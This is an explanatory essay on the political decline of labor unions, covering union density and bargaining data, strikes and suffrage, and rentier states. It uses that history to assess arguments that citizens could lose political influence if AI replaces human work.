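# What the political decline of labor unions suggests about citizens' influence when AI replaces work

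## What unions did in politics and how they declined

A labor union is an organization through which employees bargain together with their employer over pay and working conditions. Members elect its officers and pay dues that fund its staff. In most rich democracies, unions have also been active in politics for more than a century. They founded parties or allied with existing ones, raised money for campaigns, brought members to the polls and lobbied for laws that reached well beyond their own workplaces. Around 1950, roughly a third of American workers outside farming belonged to a union. In 2025, a tenth of American employees did, and membership rates have also fallen in most other rich countries. Some writers on AI expect citizens to lose influence in a similar way once the economy no longer needs their work.

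### Contracts and strikes

An employee who dislikes the terms of a job can complain or quit, but one resignation rarely costs an employer much. A strike, in which employees stop work together until the employer offers better terms, can cost a great deal. The threat alone can raise workers' bargaining power, as Mayer noted in *Union Membership Trends in the United States* (2004), so a union may gain without striking. This kind of influence is economic leverage, which comes from being able to harm others by withholding something they need, in this case work. But US federal employees may not strike, and when Mayer wrote, most state and local governments forbade their employees to strike too.

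Successful bargaining ends in a collective contract, which Europeans usually call a collective agreement, that fixes wages and conditions for a set period. Countries differ a good deal in how employers come to have one. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, requires most private employers to bargain with whatever representative a majority of their employees choose. If an employer will not recognize a union voluntarily, employees can petition a federal board for a secret ballot, provided at least 30 percent of them want a union. The act also forbade employers to intimidate or punish union supporters, as Frymer recounts in *Labor and American Politics*.

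Ljunglöf (2025), in *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2025*, explains that a Swedish company usually takes on a collective agreement by joining an employers' organization, which has negotiated with the unions for its members. A company that stays outside can accept the same terms by signing a "substitute agreement" with the union. A Swedish union can settle terms for many firms in one negotiation, while American unions mostly have to win contracts one employer at a time. This difference explains much of the variation in the figures below.

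### How unions entered politics

In Europe, unions usually entered politics through parties of their own. In 1900, British unions and several socialist societies set up the body that became the Labour Party, and union-backed social democratic parties emerged across much of the continent. These parties regularly held cabinet posts and led governments in the later twentieth century. According to *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026), the tie made unions power brokers inside the parties and gave working-class people a career path from the shop floor to elected office.

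Ahlquist and Ntounias treat the United States as the major exception. No labor party has ever governed there, and unions worked mainly through the Democratic Party. The alliance took shape in the 1930s, when Robert Wagner, a Democratic senator from New York, sponsored the labor law known as the Wagner Act and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it. American unions have therefore mostly been allies of a party that also belongs to other groups. They can give it money, volunteers and votes, or withhold them, but they never had the formal role in it that British unions had in Labour.

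Bargaining over wages may have given workers a voice in government by making them less unequal at work. Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund, in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025), describe an implicit social contract in North America and Europe after the rise of collective bargaining. Workers accepted some subordination on the job, and industrial conflict eased. In return, they gained economic security, a fairer share of resources and power, and civic respect. Frymer takes up an older argument by the political theorist Robert Dahl that the rise of the corporation left citizens with very unequal resources to bring to politics. If Dahl was right, a union that reduces this inequality at work also reduces it in politics, even if it never endorses a candidate.

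The ties between unions and parties have since loosened almost everywhere. Ahlquist and Ntounias report that the old labor parties broadened to take in educated urban professionals, that politicians from working-class backgrounds became rarer, and that unions became junior partners or ordinary interest groups. In the United States, the largest union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed Donald Trump in all three of his presidential campaigns. But in 2024 the Teamsters, one of the biggest and most powerful American unions, endorsed nobody. Its president spoke at the convention that nominated Trump, while some of its regional branches campaigned for the Democrat, Kamala Harris.

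### Four kinds of power

Labor scholars classify the sources of power a union can draw on. According to *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018), this classification builds on the work of sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver, who distinguished structural from associational power in the early 2000s. Others later added institutional and societal power.

Structural power is workers' ability to disrupt production, or to find other jobs, because of their place in the economy. They have it even before they organize. Silver divided it into two kinds. Workers have workplace bargaining power when their stoppage spreads, as on an assembly line, where a few people can easily halt production. Marketplace bargaining power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or some other income to live on. Workers can use it without any conflict by leaving for a better job,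 and an employer who wants to avoid training replacements then has to pay more.

Associational power is the strength workers gain by forming organizations with members, funds and staff. For example, a full strike fund lets members strike for longer than their own savings would allow. Researchers usually measure this power by counting members, but Schmalz and colleagues add that members must also be willing to act and feel enough solidarity to hold together in a crisis. Counting members therefore overstates the power of a large union whose members don't come to meetings.

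Institutional power consists of the rights and roles that laws or standing agreements give unions. Under the Ghent system, for instance, unions run state-supported unemployment insurance, which gives employees a reason to join that is unrelated to strikes. Schmalz and colleagues describe institutional power as a secondary form that workers usually win through structural and associational power. It can outlast both, though a hostile government may take it away.

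Societal power is the strength unions draw from public trust and from ties with other groups and parties. For example, in the campaign against the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed treaty between the European Union and the United States, unions could join a protest movement far larger than their membership. Ahlquist and Ntounias consider societal power the hardest kind of union power to observe, and they call any attempt to judge it on a large scale speculative.

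### The decline in numbers

Two measures recur in the debate. Union density is the share of employees who are union members. Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay and conditions a union contract sets, whether or not they are members.

American density rose fast and then fell slowly. Romero and Whittaker (2023), in *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data*, put it at 12.8 percent in 1935, the year of the Wagner Act, and at 34.2 percent in 1945. It stayed above 30 percent until 1961. The latest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), is 10.0 percent for 2025, which is half the 20.1 percent of 1983. (The 2025 figure leaves out October, because a government shutdown stopped the survey that month.)

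Estimates of peak union density depend on which workers are counted in the denominator. Romero and Whittaker divide union members by all nonfarm employment and get 33.5 percent for 1954, while Mayer gives 28.3 percent of employed workers for the same year. For 2022, Romero and Whittaker's measure gives 9.4 percent, slightly below the Bureau's 10.1 percent. By any of these measures, density has fallen by more than half.

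The number of union members has fallen less than the share of workers who belong to unions. Membership kept growing until 1979, when it reached about 21 million, a quarter of a century after the share had peaked. By 2025 it was 14.7 million. The share fell because employment grew much faster than membership for most of the period, and from the 1980s membership also shrank.

Almost all of the fall happened in private companies. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. private-sector union membership rate, 1929–2019* shows a peak of 35.7 percent in 1953, then 20.1 percent in 1980 and 6.2 percent in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the rate at 5.9 percent in 2025. The older numbers come from unions' financial reports and the newer ones from household surveys, so they are not fully comparable, but the change in method does not explain a drop this large. Among government employees, the rate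 fell only slightly, from 35.7 percent in 1984, the earliest year for which Romero and Whittaker give a comparable figure, to 32.9 percent in 2025. As a result, about half of all American union members now work for a government, although governments employ far fewer people than private firms do. Many of these members belong to the groups with no legal right to strike.

Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, average union density halved from 30 percent in 1985 to 15 percent in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Bargaining coverage fell less steeply, from 47 percent to about 34 percent. National arrangements differ greatly. The table below compares the United States with four European countries. The British figures come from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to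 2025* (2026) and the Swedish ones from Ljunglöf. For France and Germany, density comes from worker-participation.eu, which uses the OECD's database, and coverage from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026).

| Country | Union density | Bargaining coverage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.0% (2025) | 11.2% (2025) |
| United Kingdom | 22.4% (2025) | 39.9% (2025) |
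| Germany | 14.1% (2023/24) | 49% (2024) |
| France | 10.1% (2019) | 98% (2024) |
| Sweden | 66% (2025) | 88% (2025) |

Almost the same share of employees belong to unions in France and the United States, yet union contracts cover nearly every French employee and only about one in nine Americans. The OECD attributes such gaps to how bargaining works. Where unions negotiate with an employers' association for a whole industry, the agreement usually applies to everyone who works for the association's member firms, and in some countries the government then extends it to the rest of the industry. Coverage in these systems depends on how many employers join, and employer membership has been much more stable than union membership. About 55 percent of private-sector employees in the OECD work for a firm that belongs to an employers' organization, compared with 59 percent in the 1980s.

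But high coverage is weak evidence of strong unions. The OECD warns that coverage can be high even where unions have little bargaining power, or where agreements have expired but their terms remain formally valid. Low density, meanwhile, can understate unions' strength. French unions have few members but have repeatedly brought workers out in mass actions. Coverage figures are also uncertain. The British figure of 39.9 percent comes from a survey of employers. When the government asked employees, only 26.1 percent said that a union agreement affected their pay and conditions. The Department for Business and Trade suspects that some people do not know how their pay is set.

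German unions long opposed a legal minimum wage, arguing that setting a wage floor was their job. But their bargaining power declined, and by 2015, Ahlquist and Ntounias write, the major unions had recognized that they could not protect vulnerable workers in several industries by bargaining, and they accepted a minimum wage set by law.

### From needed work to political representation

Unions' political influence grows out of workers' bargaining power. Because employers need people's work, workers can bargain by threatening to withhold it. Successful bargaining gives people a reason to join a union and pay dues. The union then uses its members and their dues to supply votes and candidates and to pressure officials, which gives its members political representation they would not have had as individuals.

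The chain contains two kinds of mechanism for gaining influence. Economic mechanisms, such as a strike that frightens a government, work only while people's labor is needed. Organizational mechanisms work through members, money, information, contact and votes. A voter drive, for example, does not itself require the voters to have jobs. In the chain, the organizational mechanisms grew out of the economic ones, but that does not settle whether they still depend on them.

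Union density in the United States nearly tripled in the ten years after Congress passed the Wagner Act, which suggests that unions not only gave workers political representation but also grew because of it. Those ten years also included a world war and an acute labor shortage, so the law was not the only cause of the growth.

Workers' later loss of influence can be explained in two ways. The first is that strikes did less harm to employers and governments, as companies moved plants abroad and unemployment made strikers easier to replace. On this account, the shrinking of the unions was a symptom. The second is that workers lost influence because their unions shrank, since fewer members meant less money, fewer staff and weaker ties among those who remained. Schmalz and colleagues give both explanations. They attribute the American and European decline to dwindling structural power, and then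 say that it showed most clearly in dwindling associational power.

The difference matters because the two readings imply different remedies. If people lost influence because they lost leverage, an organization of people whose work nobody needs would be weak however many joined it. If they lost influence because they were less organized, they could in principle rebuild it on another basis. Ahlquist and Ntounias lean toward the leverage reading, since they hold that associational power depends on structural power and fell along with it. Schmalz and colleagues give organization a larger role, arguing that it can partly make up for a lack of structural power but not fully replace it. Their example is IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, which defied the general decline by changing its structure and recruiting new groups of members.

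Union density measures organization but does not directly measure leverage, so it cannot show which mattered more. Cases where workers had one without the other are more useful. American government employees kept their unions while often lacking the right to strike, but they are not a clear case of organization without leverage, because schools and fire departments still need their work. Sweden comes closer to a test, since its unions have a role in unemployment insurance and so have something to offer people without a job. Even there, Ljunglöf found that 29 percent of the unemployed belonged to a union in 2025, against 66 percent of employees. Much of that gap reflects unemployed people under 25, few of whom had joined.

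## The argument that citizens have influence because their work is needed

Some writers on AI make a claim about citizens in general that resembles the leverage explanation of union decline. They argue that governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people largely because they need them, and that AI could end the need. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies depend on ordinary people for work, taxes and military service.
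2. This dependence gives them a reason to provide what people want.
3. AI and robots could replace most of what people contribute.
4. Governments and companies would then have less reason to provide what people want.
5. Votes, laws and moral commitments would not make up for the loss.

The last step is the easiest to dispute, because people in a democracy can influence the government in ways unrelated to their jobs.

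### Why governments and companies need people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxes for a state or profits for a company. They also affect whether leaders stay in power, by voting or by threatening to overthrow them. A government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it gains from building schools and roads and running reliable courts. Companies have a similar incentive. Skilled programmers in Silicon Valley had marketplace bargaining power because they could easily leave for a competitor, so technology firms offered their employees stock options, free meals and even laundry.

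*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts more weight on soldiers and everyday cooperation. Drawing on Charles Tilly's work on how European states formed, it argues that governments extended political rights and schooling partly because they needed motivated armies and educated workers. Governments also need most people to pay taxes and obey laws without being forced. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders.

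Drago and Laine take an older military example from research by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Ironworking later allowed states to arm many more foot soldiers. Power became less centralized, and economic inequality fell.

Drago and Laine see dependence on citizens' work as only part of the explanation. They also credit the liberal ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor. They expect AI to add to wealth and to affect ideas in complicated ways, but they worry that it would remove the incentive that dependence creates.

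### What would change if AI did the work

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a short version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose this economic leverage, the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei expects AI to be different because it would also be good at the new jobs, making it a general substitute for human labor.

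Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This could happen even if no AI system seized power and each one did what its owner asked. A company that insists on human decisions where AI is faster and cheaper will lose business to competitors that use AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.

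Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people now keep institutions working in their interest more by taking part in them than by deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. For example, people earn wages and spend them, so companies have to produce what people want, although nobody planned this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the effect is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody has been able to observe directly how much it matters.

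If citizens lose influence in one area, they could also lose it in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI and on shaping public opinion, while the people they replaced have less to spend on either. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the state would reliably correct what goes wrong in the economy.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a more extreme outcome, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He compares it with feudalism, in which lords specialized in violence and depended on peasants, stewards and craftsmen to grow their food and run their estates. This dependence came with obligations.

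A rich family with advanced robots might not need anyone else's work. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer pays wages or sells anything, so the government has almost nothing to tax. Carvalho concludes that such elites would have no incentive to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

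In this scenario, economic leverage would pass to the companies that supply AI. They could cut off a country or a rival firm from AI systems it relied on, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The companies would lose much of this power, he adds, if capable AI became cheap for anyone to run, but elites would still not need workers.

### The Acemoglu–Robinson model

Carvalho builds on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would then tax them. Britain extended voting rights in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927.

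Their model has a rich elite that rules a poor majority. In some periods, the poor have a real opportunity to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital, and the poor share what is left. When the poor have this opportunity, the elite can either keep power and pay them through taxes on income, or extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets the taxes. In the model, nobody can take the vote away again.

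The elite would rather pay the poor than give up power. But the poor have good reason to distrust the offer, because the payments will stop when the threat of revolution passes. Whether they accept depends on how often they can make that threat, which Acemoglu and Robinson represent as a probability, q, in each period.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the poor are four-fifths of the population and earn 50 each, while members of the elite earn 300 each. Taxes cannot exceed 20 percent, because above that rate people would move their capital into home production, which the government cannot tax. With a 20 percent tax and the revenue shared equally, a poor person ends up with 60 and a member of the elite with 260. A revolution that destroyed 56 percent of the capital would leave each poor person with 55 and the elite with nothing.

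If the elite pays only when it faces a threat, a poor person's average income over many periods is 50 + 10q. This is more than the 55 from a revolution only if q is above one half (or slightly less, if people care more about income now than later). If q is lower, the poor will not accept the payments, and the elite extends the vote because it would keep 260 under democracy and nothing after a revolution.

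A well-organized poor population can threaten revolution often, so in this model it is more likely to get payments and less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state while its elite kept power. (German men could already vote for a national parliament, but the government did not answer to it.)

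The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the prize, uses a simpler version of the model to show why trust matters. In that model, the elite would never extend the vote if it could make a binding promise about future taxes and payments.

Work plays a much smaller part in this model than in the argument about AI. The poor threaten to seize property, which people without jobs could also do. Carvalho connects the threat to work by adding that unrest would have disrupted industrial production. If AI did the work, elites would no longer need to fear that disruption, but they might still fear losing their property. In the model, revolution is more attractive to the poor when the rich own more, so AI that concentrated wealth could strengthen the threat.

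For the threat of revolution to fade, governments would also have to get better at suppressing revolts, which the writers on AI expect. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and may refuse to act against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove much of this check, and that AI surveillance might stop protests before they had any effect. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped to quell it. This is evidence that surveillance can weaken protest, but the Chinese economy still needed the work of the people being watched. The argument therefore relies on AI changing both production and policing, and one could change much faster than the other.

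### A simplified calculation

A small formula helps to separate organization from economic leverage. It is a simplification and is not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Suppose people threaten to stop work, and elites can end the threat by making a concession. The most that elites would concede is the loss they expect if they refuse:

maximum concession = p × d × Y

Here p is the chance that people act together, d is the share of output lost if they do, and Y is total output.

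| Situation | p | d | Y | Maximum concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 |
| Organization weakens | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 |
| AI replaces most work | 0.5 | 0.03 | 100 | 1.5 |
| AI replaces most work, and everyone organizes | 1 | 0.03 | 100 | 3 |

Elites have little reason to listen when organization collapses or when AI does most of the work. People who have lost only their organization can rebuild it and get back to 15, but if AI has replaced most of the work, they cannot get above 3 even when everyone takes part. The two explanations of union decline correspond to a fall in p and a fall in d.

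The formula treats p and d as independent, but they probably are not. People have less reason to join an organization whose threats do little damage, so a fall in d may also lower p. The damage also differs between groups. A few workers whose jobs are hard to automate might still stop much of production, but they could use that power to bargain only for themselves. An AI company that could cut off its customers would be in a much stronger position. Its d would be high, and its p would be close to 1 because it would not have to persuade thousands of people to act together.

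Output may not stay at 100 either. If AI raised it tenfold, the concession in the third row would be 15 again, but that would be 1.5 percent of output instead of 15 percent. People might live well and still have little say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that apparent prosperity could hide it.

The formula excludes votes because they are a separate route to influence. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so its weight does not depend directly on d. But d may still affect voters' influence indirectly, because wages pay for union dues and campaign donations, and because elites who no longer fear work stoppages may be more willing to weaken elections.

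### States that live on oil

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so the writers look for evidence in countries where the government gets its money from oil or minerals. Political scientists call these rentier states. Rent here means income from owning a resource. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* credits the modern meaning of the term to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to cases where the rents go directly to the state and only a few people help generate them.

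Governments that get their revenue from oil have less need to tax their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that these governments also have less reason to educate them, since a better-educated population does not produce more oil. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep powerful groups loyal.

Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of government revenue for early signs of the same problem. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They expect taxes on AI companies to move other countries in that direction.

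But countries with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, as the government rapidly expanded public services. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept the oil money.

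Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced. Where a revolt was a real danger, as in Oman, rulers built welfare states to prevent it. This counts against the simplest version of the argument about AI, because the Omani government provided for its citizens even though it did not need their work for revenue. But the ruler kept his power, so these services resemble the payments in the Acemoglu–Robinson model. Drago and Laine object that such a ruler could return to repression at any time, and that AI surveillance would make revolts less threatening.

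Researchers also disagree about whether and when oil harms democracy. Most published studies find that it does, but some careful ones find no effect, or find harm only in certain places or after the price increases of the 1970s. A minority find that oil helps democracy.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has been a stable democracy since 1905, and had a capable bureaucracy and little corruption before it found oil. The government put its oil income into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Wiens (2013) offers an explanation in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*. In his model, leaders who faced few limits on their power before the money arrived have little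 incentive to accept them afterwards. If the same holds for AI, today's established democracies start from a better position than most oil states did.

Drago and Laine reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. A more basic problem is that Norway still needs its citizens' work. Drago and Laine estimate that about 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its ministries and army. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can handle a large income that does not come from its citizens' work, but it doesn't show what happens when the state no longer needs that work at all. Drago and Laine add that oil eventually runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them, and they see no such limit on AI.

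### Whether votes and rights would last

An unemployed citizen has the same vote as an employed one and the same right to take the government to court. The Acemoglu–Robinson model also gives a reason to expect the vote to outlast the threat that won it. In the model, payments to the poor stop when the elite no longer feels threatened, but the vote remains. The poor therefore hold out for the vote as a way to turn temporary leverage into permanent influence.

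However, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent, arguing that it is hard to exclude people from politics once parties have formed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that people will fight to protect organizations they have built, such as parties and unions, and that the public has more control over the military in a democracy. It notes that all 27 countries that one dataset classifies as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But comparing only those two years leaves out the collapses between the world wars, such as Germany's. AI may also weaken some of the protections the Academy lists. Unions have already shrunk, and automated weapons could let a coup succeed with fewer people's cooperation.

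*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) presents a later model in which elites can overthrow democracy. Because democracy redistributes wealth, the rich have a motive for a coup, and very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. If AI made wealth much more unequal, the model would predict more danger for democracy, even where voting rights were secure at the start.

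Elections could also continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither the politicians nor the voters can understand what the government does. Responsiveness, meaning how closely officials' decisions follow the opinions of a given group of citizens, could then fall without a coup.

Amodei is more concerned about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of the US economy in his day, which would be about $600 billion now. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei worries that fortunes this large would let a few people effectively control policy, and he thinks this may already be starting. If so, the cause would be wealth more than AI's replacement of workers, since most people's work is still in demand.

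The history of the vote only partly supports the argument. Acemoglu and Robinson regard the threat of revolution as the main reason that poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. But they think three other causes probably contributed too, especially to votes for women: elites' values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. Competition between factions would work differently from a threat, because a party that needs votes to win has a reason to court people without jobs, even if the economy doesn't need their work.

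Democracies also support many people who do not work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. If governments care only about people whose work they need, some of this spending still makes sense, because schools train future workers and people of working age support pensions that they expect to receive themselves. But it is harder to explain why governments pay for the care of people who will never work.

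Still, today's welfare states depend on a working majority that pays much of their cost and has economic leverage. If AI replaced most workers, the majority would need support, and AI's owners would have to provide much of the money. Carvalho argues that public education, healthcare and pensions owe much to elites' need for healthy and skilled workers, and that elites might dismantle them once that need ended.

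Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if the payments continue, the government would have economic leverage over the people who live on them. It could withhold their income, and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

Amodei is somewhat more hopeful about redistribution. He favors higher taxes on the rich and warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob." This warning is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites make concessions. It holds only if people whose work nobody needs could still force a tax on billionaires, through elections or unrest.

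## How strikes gave workers political influence

Governments can ignore most strikes, which concern pay or conditions at one employer. A strike gives workers political influence only if the losses spread to people whose complaints the government cannot ignore, and the government would rather make a concession than send in troops or wait for the strikers to run out of money. Around 1900, coal miners were best placed to create these conditions.

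### From the mine to the government

Industrial countries ran on coal, which came from a few regions and traveled along a small number of railways, canals and ports. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that this gave workers at the main junctions a new kind of political power, because they could cut off a whole country's energy supply. Miners were also used to making their own decisions, since they often worked in pairs, far from any supervisor. Many of their strikes defended this independence against machines, longer hours or lower pay. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries.

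A coal strike first reduced the mine owner's sales. As customers used up their stocks, factories and railways slowed down. Strikes also often spread from the mines to railway workers, dockers and sailors. In March 1890, 260,000 people stopped work in the mines of England and Wales, and newspapers reported that the large factories in the north were about to run out of coal. By that point, many people besides the mine owners wanted a settlement.

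Governments sometimes made concessions quickly. After two waves of coal strikes in 1889, the German emperor Wilhelm II dropped the hard line of his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and backed labor reforms. In the United States, the killing of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914 caused a political crisis for the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines. The family hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labor minister, to find a better way to manage workers. King warned in 1918 that closing the mines and railways could paralyze a country more effectively than a wartime blockade. King later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state.

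Fear of revolution also produced concessions. Rasmussen and Knutsen found in *Reforming to Survive* that states facing greater revolutionary threats expanded their social policies more. Mitchell adds that industrialists and their political allies accepted welfare programs and universal suffrage partly to weaken workers' mobilization. If so, strikers won lasting rights partly because those who conceded them hoped for fewer strikes.

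### What defeats a strike

Two disputes in Britain show how much miners' leverage depended on coal stocks. In the winter of 1973–74, miners first refused overtime and then went on strike. The government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election over who governed Britain, then lost office. Before the miners struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large coal stocks at the power stations. The strikers went back to work after a year, without an agreement. Nearly all miners belonged to the union in both disputes, but many kept working in 1984, so the union had lost some unity as well as some leverage.

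Employers can also replace the strikers. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, analyzed 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886, using records that federal agents compiled from interviews with employers and workers. The strikers won at least some of their demands in 53 percent of cases. Union backing raised the chance of success by about 14 percentage points. Replacement workers, whom employers used in about 40 percent of strikes, lowered it by about 33 points. All the measures of solidarity combined, including union backing, financial support and the share of the workforce that took part, raised it by roughly the same amount.

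Employers may have hired replacements mostly where a strike was already weak, which could explain some of the 33 points. Isaac and colleagues adjusted for the strikers' wages, the length of the strike and its cost to the employer, but they could not rule this out. Still, the result fits employers' financial incentives, since hiring replacements saves money if they cost less than the lost production and the strikers' demands together. Replacements were less common in remote mining regions, where bringing them in was probably expensive. Replacements could also refuse the job. Foundry owners in Newark brought in 50 men from New York, who declined to work when they learned of the strike and demanded a day's pay for the trip.

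Policing may also have affected whether strikes succeeded. In New York, where merchants and manufacturers ran the city government, police clubbed strikers at the Steinway piano factory and escorted replacements inside. Chicago's mayor, Carter Harrison, relied on a coalition that included organized labor, and he appointed police commanders who sympathized with workers. Replacements lowered strikers' chance of success by about 35 percentage points in New York and 21 in Chicago. Two cities are too few to prove that policing caused the gap. But if it did, workers' influence at the ballot box protected their economic leverage, whereas usually economic leverage leads to political influence.

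Finally, strikers have to live without wages. Strikes with financial support succeeded more often in the American data, and long strikes were more likely to fail. In the p × d × Y formula, stocks and replacements reduce the damage, while hunger and police violence reduce the number of people willing to take part.

### Strikes for the right to vote

In some strikes, workers made demands on the government from the start. In April 1893, the Belgian parliament blocked a proposal to give the vote to all men over 25. The Belgian Labour Party, under pressure from coal miners, called a general strike, and about 200,000 workers took part. Security forces killed between 13 and 20 of them. But conservatives feared a revolution, and within a week parliament passed the reform it had blocked, which increased the number of voters tenfold. Women still could not vote, and some men received more than one vote.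 The next year, socialists entered parliament for the first time.

Belgian workers then struck twice to abolish the extra votes. In 1902 they failed, and 12 strikers died. In 1913 the party planned for ten months and brought out at least 300,000 people in a mostly peaceful strike, but it won only a promise of reform, which the First World War delayed. Parliament abolished the extra votes in 1919. The first strike was the least prepared of the three, but it won the most. Its size had surprised even the party's leaders, and it may have worked because it looked like the beginning of a revolution and so was more frightening than a planned and peaceful stoppage.

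Sweden had its own suffrage strike in May 1902, when only 28 percent of men over 21 could vote. More than 100,000 workers stopped work for three days while parliament debated reform. Because everyone knew when the strike would end, employers and the government could wait it out. Parliament passed no reform that year and asked the government to look at the question again. Meanwhile, employers founded a national association to resist the unions.

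Sweden's parliament completed a reform in early 1909 that gave most men the vote for its lower chamber. That August, the employers' association locked out workers during a recession, and the unions responded with a general strike of more than 300,000 people. The strike failed after a month, and many members left the unions. But men kept the vote, and first used it under the new rules in 1911. The strike of 1902 may have helped to put the reform on the agenda, but the right to vote did not depend on the unions' ability to repeat that strike.

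### Coal, oil and democracy

Mitchell argues more broadly that coal helped make mass democracy possible, because it brought people together in cities and gave workers control over the energy supply. Oil, he argues, then made democracy harder to extend, because it needed fewer workers and they had a harder time stopping its flow. He later developed this argument in a book also called *Carbon Democracy*.

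Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so a well needs far fewer workers than a mine, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace much of the railway labor. Coal moved mainly along fixed routes, and little of it crossed an ocean. But oil tankers often left port before anyone had decided their destination, so a company could respond to a strike in one country by sending oil from another. Mitchell compares the oil network to an electrical grid, in which the flow can switch to another path when one is blocked.

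Political decisions sped up the shift from coal to oil. After the Second World War, American planners diverted scarce steel and some of the Marshall Plan's aid for Europe to a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean. According to Mitchell, they justified this partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners.

But some of Mitchell's examples suggest that oil workers had considerable leverage. In 1948, Iraqi strikers shut down a pumping station that other stations relied on for fuel. They held it for two weeks, until the oil company surrounded the site with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. In 1956, oil workers in Saudi Arabia held a general strike and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. The American oil company identified their leaders to the Saudi security forces, which jailed or deported them. These workers could stop the flow of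 oil, at least for a time. They lost to governments and companies that were willing to use force, and similar force might have defeated coal miners.

The argument about coal also fits poorly with the timing of Britain's three big extensions of the vote in the nineteenth century, which all came before the great coal strike of 1890. Elsewhere, coal supported very different governments. The historian Victor Seow, who studied the huge Fushun colliery in Manchuria, describes how coal there served the ambitions of Japanese imperial and later Chinese rulers, with engineers and officials in charge and little power for the miners. A country could therefore depend on coal even if its miners were not free to withhold it.

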